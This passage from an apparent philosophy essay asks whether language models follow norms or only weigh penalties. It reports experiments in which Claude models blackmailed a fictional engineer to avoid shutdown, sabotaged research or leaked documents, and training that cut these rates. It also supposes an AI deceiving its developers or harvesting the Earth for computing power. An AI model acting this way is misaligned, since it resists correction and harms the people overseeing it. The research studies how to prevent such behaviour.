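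There isn't always a company to blame for what a chatbot says, since someone may run a freely available model on their own laptop. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

### An octopus that knows about bears

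An older objection is that a model can't know what "stick" means, because it has only encountered the word, never a stick. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. A bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't be able to help her.

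Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, points out that most people would give poor advice about bears too. The octopus would do much better if it had also listened to two islanders who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. Gubelmann holds that words get their meaning from conventions about correct and incorrect use, not from a mapping of words onto things. If so, a model's lack of contact with sticks doesn't prevent its words from having meaning. But better advice wouldn't show that the octopus follows the islanders' conventions, because an octopus that only predicted what an islander would say next would give the same advice.

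According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Gubelmann also thinks that training on human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices. The paper objects that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it and bears no real responsibility for what it produces. The objection is right about reward, which changes a model without giving it anything to question, much as selection changed bees. But models are also corrected in words. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, a good model disagrees and shows why, and if the user points out a real mistake, it takes its answer back. Ginsborg's child also stuck to 42 when an adult suggested 43. A model that accepts good corrections and resists bad ones, rather than agreeing with anyone who insists, is at least doing what we would expect of someone who responds to reasons.

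Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over these systems to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. That seems true here, since someone could accept Gubelmann's view of meaning and still agree with Fenoglio that models have no standing. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position in between, which Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*. The coat example fits this description rather well, because the chatbot owes the customer nothing but its sentence may have changed what the shop owes her.

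### A group that won't say why

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can join a group by working out its rules. They made up 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble". Two models that knew the norm discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that didn't. Whenever the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." The newcomer had a good reason to learn the norm, because its answers improved when it could read the others' reasoning.

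A newcomer given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed, even when it ran on the much stronger Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added components that compared messages, looked for the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. These helped, but how much depended on the type of norm and the model each component used.

In a further test, the group had habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the habits were to include a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The system learned a description that required all four. The better a model followed the real norm, the more it copied the habits too, even when copying them carried an explicit penalty. Components that attended to the refusals copied somewhat less. Children also imitate unnecessary actions, but Wynn and colleagues explain that children do this because they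 take the actions to be norms, and do it less when the actions have another explanation or imitation has a downside.

So the models failed to distinguish norms from regularities, although they could state their findings as rules in fluent English. Being good at explaining rules evidently doesn't make a system good at telling which patterns are rules. However, the experiment removed the help that models use best. A person who kept getting no response would eventually ask what was wrong, but asking wouldn't have helped in this group. The newcomer was also a small model, Gemma-3 4B, though the components could use larger ones.

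### Fines and fees

Even a model that found the right rule might not treat breaking it as wrong. A library can treat its charge for overdue books as a fine, which implies that the borrower did something wrong, or as a fee for keeping the book longer, which does not. Baum and colleagues argue that reward can teach a model only something like the fee, which they call a price. Their argument is directed at alignment training, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

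Their example is an agent that handles someone's email and must keep private messages private while negotiating a deal. As a norm, this requirement rules out disclosure as a way to close the deal, so the deal gives the agent no reason to disclose. The norm needn't be absolute. If a message reveals a threat to somebody's safety, forwarding it may be right, but another norm justifies this, not the deal.

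Now suppose that training subtracts 50 points for each disclosure. An agent that adds up points will keep quiet for a deal worth 10 and disclose for a deal worth 60. Raising the penalty to 500 only means that the deal has to be bigger. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment training shapes a model only by making behaviour more likely the more reward it earns.
2. A reward can instil a norm only as a cost. It can't remove an action from the options that the agent weighs.
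3. So the agent will break the norm whenever the gain outweighs the cost.

The berry agents fit this well. For them, a forbidden berry was worth eating whenever the chance of a hit was low enough.

The first premise may seem out of date, because developers now also give models norms in words. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, and it plays a crucial role in training. Like the bus timetable, it sets a standard that doesn't depend on what usually happens, and Anthropic acknowledges in the text that Claude may not always meet that standard. Baum and colleagues reply that such a text is only an input, and that scored behaviour determines what the model does with it. This is Wittgenstein's regress again, since no document can fix how it should be applied. But people face the same regress, and they learn to apply rules partly through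 praise and blame.

A footnote contains a more important concession, which is that the point about penalties doesn't cover training on demonstrations or on documents that explain the norms, because such training doesn't penalize violations. This is a large exception, since developers use a lot of such training.

The second premise moves from how training works to the claim that the trained agent chooses by weighing gains against losses. Baum and colleagues allow that something like a constraint might emerge inside a network, but say that nothing in the reward selects for it. The reward might not select for weighing either. If disclosure always reduced the total reward during training, an agent that never considered it would get exactly as much reward as one that weighed it and declined. Natural selection also favoured traits only for their effect on the number of descendants, yet some people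 refuse bribes without working out what they are worth. If an agent can only weigh gains against losses, it can't treat a norm as anything but a penalty to be weighed, whatever its training was like. The premise therefore assumes what the argument had to show.

Baum and colleagues also grant that two separate scores in a strict order would stop a large gain on the task from outweighing the norm. The agent would use the task score only to choose between options that scored equally well on the norm. They object that this fixes the order of priority in advance, whereas what overrides a real norm varies with the situation.

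As evidence, they cite experiments in which models blackmailed people or leaked documents when there was no other way to reach their goals. The models' reasoning included statements that this was wrong, but they did it anyway. An agent that only weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against what it would gain would behave like this, but so would a person who believes that bribery is wrong and takes a bribe. Knowing what they do afterwards would help to tell the two apart, for instance whether they regard the matter as settled once they have been penalised. The argument is a good reason not to assume that reward has taught a model more than to weigh penalties, but it doesn't show that reward couldn't have done so.

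For the most important norms, Baum and colleagues would rather make violations impossible, for example by denying the agent access to a file. This may well be safer, but the agent is then no longer following the norm, just as a chess website that rejects illegal moves doesn't teach anyone how a bishop moves.

### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly used the kind of training that the footnote exempts. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers measured how often a model committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios designed to elicit each behaviour. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured the size of each set in tokens (words or parts of words).

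| Training text | Tokens | How often the model took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the assistant doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the assistant is more likely to discuss its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

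The researchers got the reasons in the third row by telling the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about its role and act openly. They deleted these instructions before training. For the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved on the test 19% of the time, so training on conversations about ethics was not enough. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on cases like the test.

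In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results rule out the narrowest explanation, that the model learned to recognise the test. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model doesn't have to act. Whatever carried over must be general enough to cover both giving advice about a temptation and resisting one, but a regularity in behaviour can be that general too.

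Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly supports this reading. They think the original model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in stories tend to act. In one scenario it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, even though the reasons against sabotaging research don't depend on the AI's name. So the training may have taught the model to play a decent character in more settings. The researchers also admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

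They checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also answered open-ended questions more in line with it, and blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and this difference remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone can similarly know a club's rules by heart before she feels that they are her own.

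To find out whether the reasons worked as reasons, researchers could change a case so that the reason no longer applies. For example, revealing a secret isn't a betrayal if its owner asks the model to reveal it, but a model that had only learned to avoid secrets would still refuse. Researchers could also train a model on explanations that are equally fluent but unrelated to the decision. If these worked just as well, the reasons would not explain why the training carried over to new cases. The published comparisons, between plain and explained refusals and between first drafts and rewritten advice, don't separate these possibilities, so for now a broader regularity is enough to explain the results. That regularity could still be the beginning of understanding, because a person who understands a reason also behaves regularly, and the difference shows only in cases like the one where the secret's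 owner gives permission.

### Honesty by honest means

Practices may be useful for alignment whether or not models take part in them. Some philosophers who apply Wittgenstein's later work to alignment start from the idea that people are misaligned too, like the pupil who continues "+2" in his own way. But psychology, social training and culture usually lead people to carry out instructions in the same way. A manager who asks for fewer complaints doesn't have to add that nobody should delete them. Programmers can help by making their instructions more precise, but precision alone can't replace what shared training does for people. So developers should also shape how machines learn, with these human influences in mind. The approach concerns only whether a machine does what people expect, not whether it understands them.

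This explains why vague requests work so well between people, and why the same requests to a machine can go badly wrong. It is less helpful in cases that people's shared training doesn't cover. When a tribe first argues about *en passant*, a machine that had learned everything the players know would have no better answer than they do.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* makes the more radical argument that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. It argues that people instead fit their actions to practices, a notion it takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice has its own criteria for judging actions, and doing well by those criteria tends to make it possible to do well again. The main example is mathematics as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it, in which good work leads to more good work. A mathematician wants her subject to flourish,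 but she tries to promote it through proofs and clear explanations, not by bribing journal editors. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

The same formula is supposed to make virtues like honesty safer in an AI. If an AI's goal were to be as honest as possible over its lifetime, it might deceive its developers today to stop them from making it less honest later. A rule such as "never lie" avoids this, but an advanced system may find ways around the rule. An agent that promotes honesty honestly would choose the action with the highest total:

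value = honesty of this action + expected honesty of later actions

The score for honesty now and the score for future honesty each have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. A lie that scores 1 now can total at most 4, however much future honesty it secures, so the agent will prefer a frank answer that scores 9 now. But the agent can still give up a little honesty now for more later. It will prefer an answer that scores 8 now and 3 for the future, a total of 11, to one that scores 9 and 1, a total of 10.

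Limits like these also bear on Baum and colleagues' argument. Honesty is still weighed against other gains, but future honesty can never add enough to outweigh a serious lie. A single total can therefore still rule out serious lies, if every other gain, including the value of closing a deal, is limited in the same way. Baum and colleagues could reply that a reward with limits might not produce an agent that has them.

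The essay acknowledges a harder problem, which is where a practice ends. It isn't obvious that a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office, or that an AI mathematician is doing it when it opens a programming console or harvests the Earth for computing power. The essay therefore adds support practices, such as the work of a couples' therapist, who helps a relationship without being part of it. But a therapist AI on Mars might still harvest the Earth to serve one couple better. The essay proposes that kindness, honesty and similar virtues should be practices that govern how an agent does everything else.

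Training such an agent requires rating how kind or honest each action is. The essay suggests that a language model could give the first ratings, and that human experts could judge whether each improved version captures the concept better. The experts would apply a standard from their own practice, and the agent would receive it in the form of a reward.
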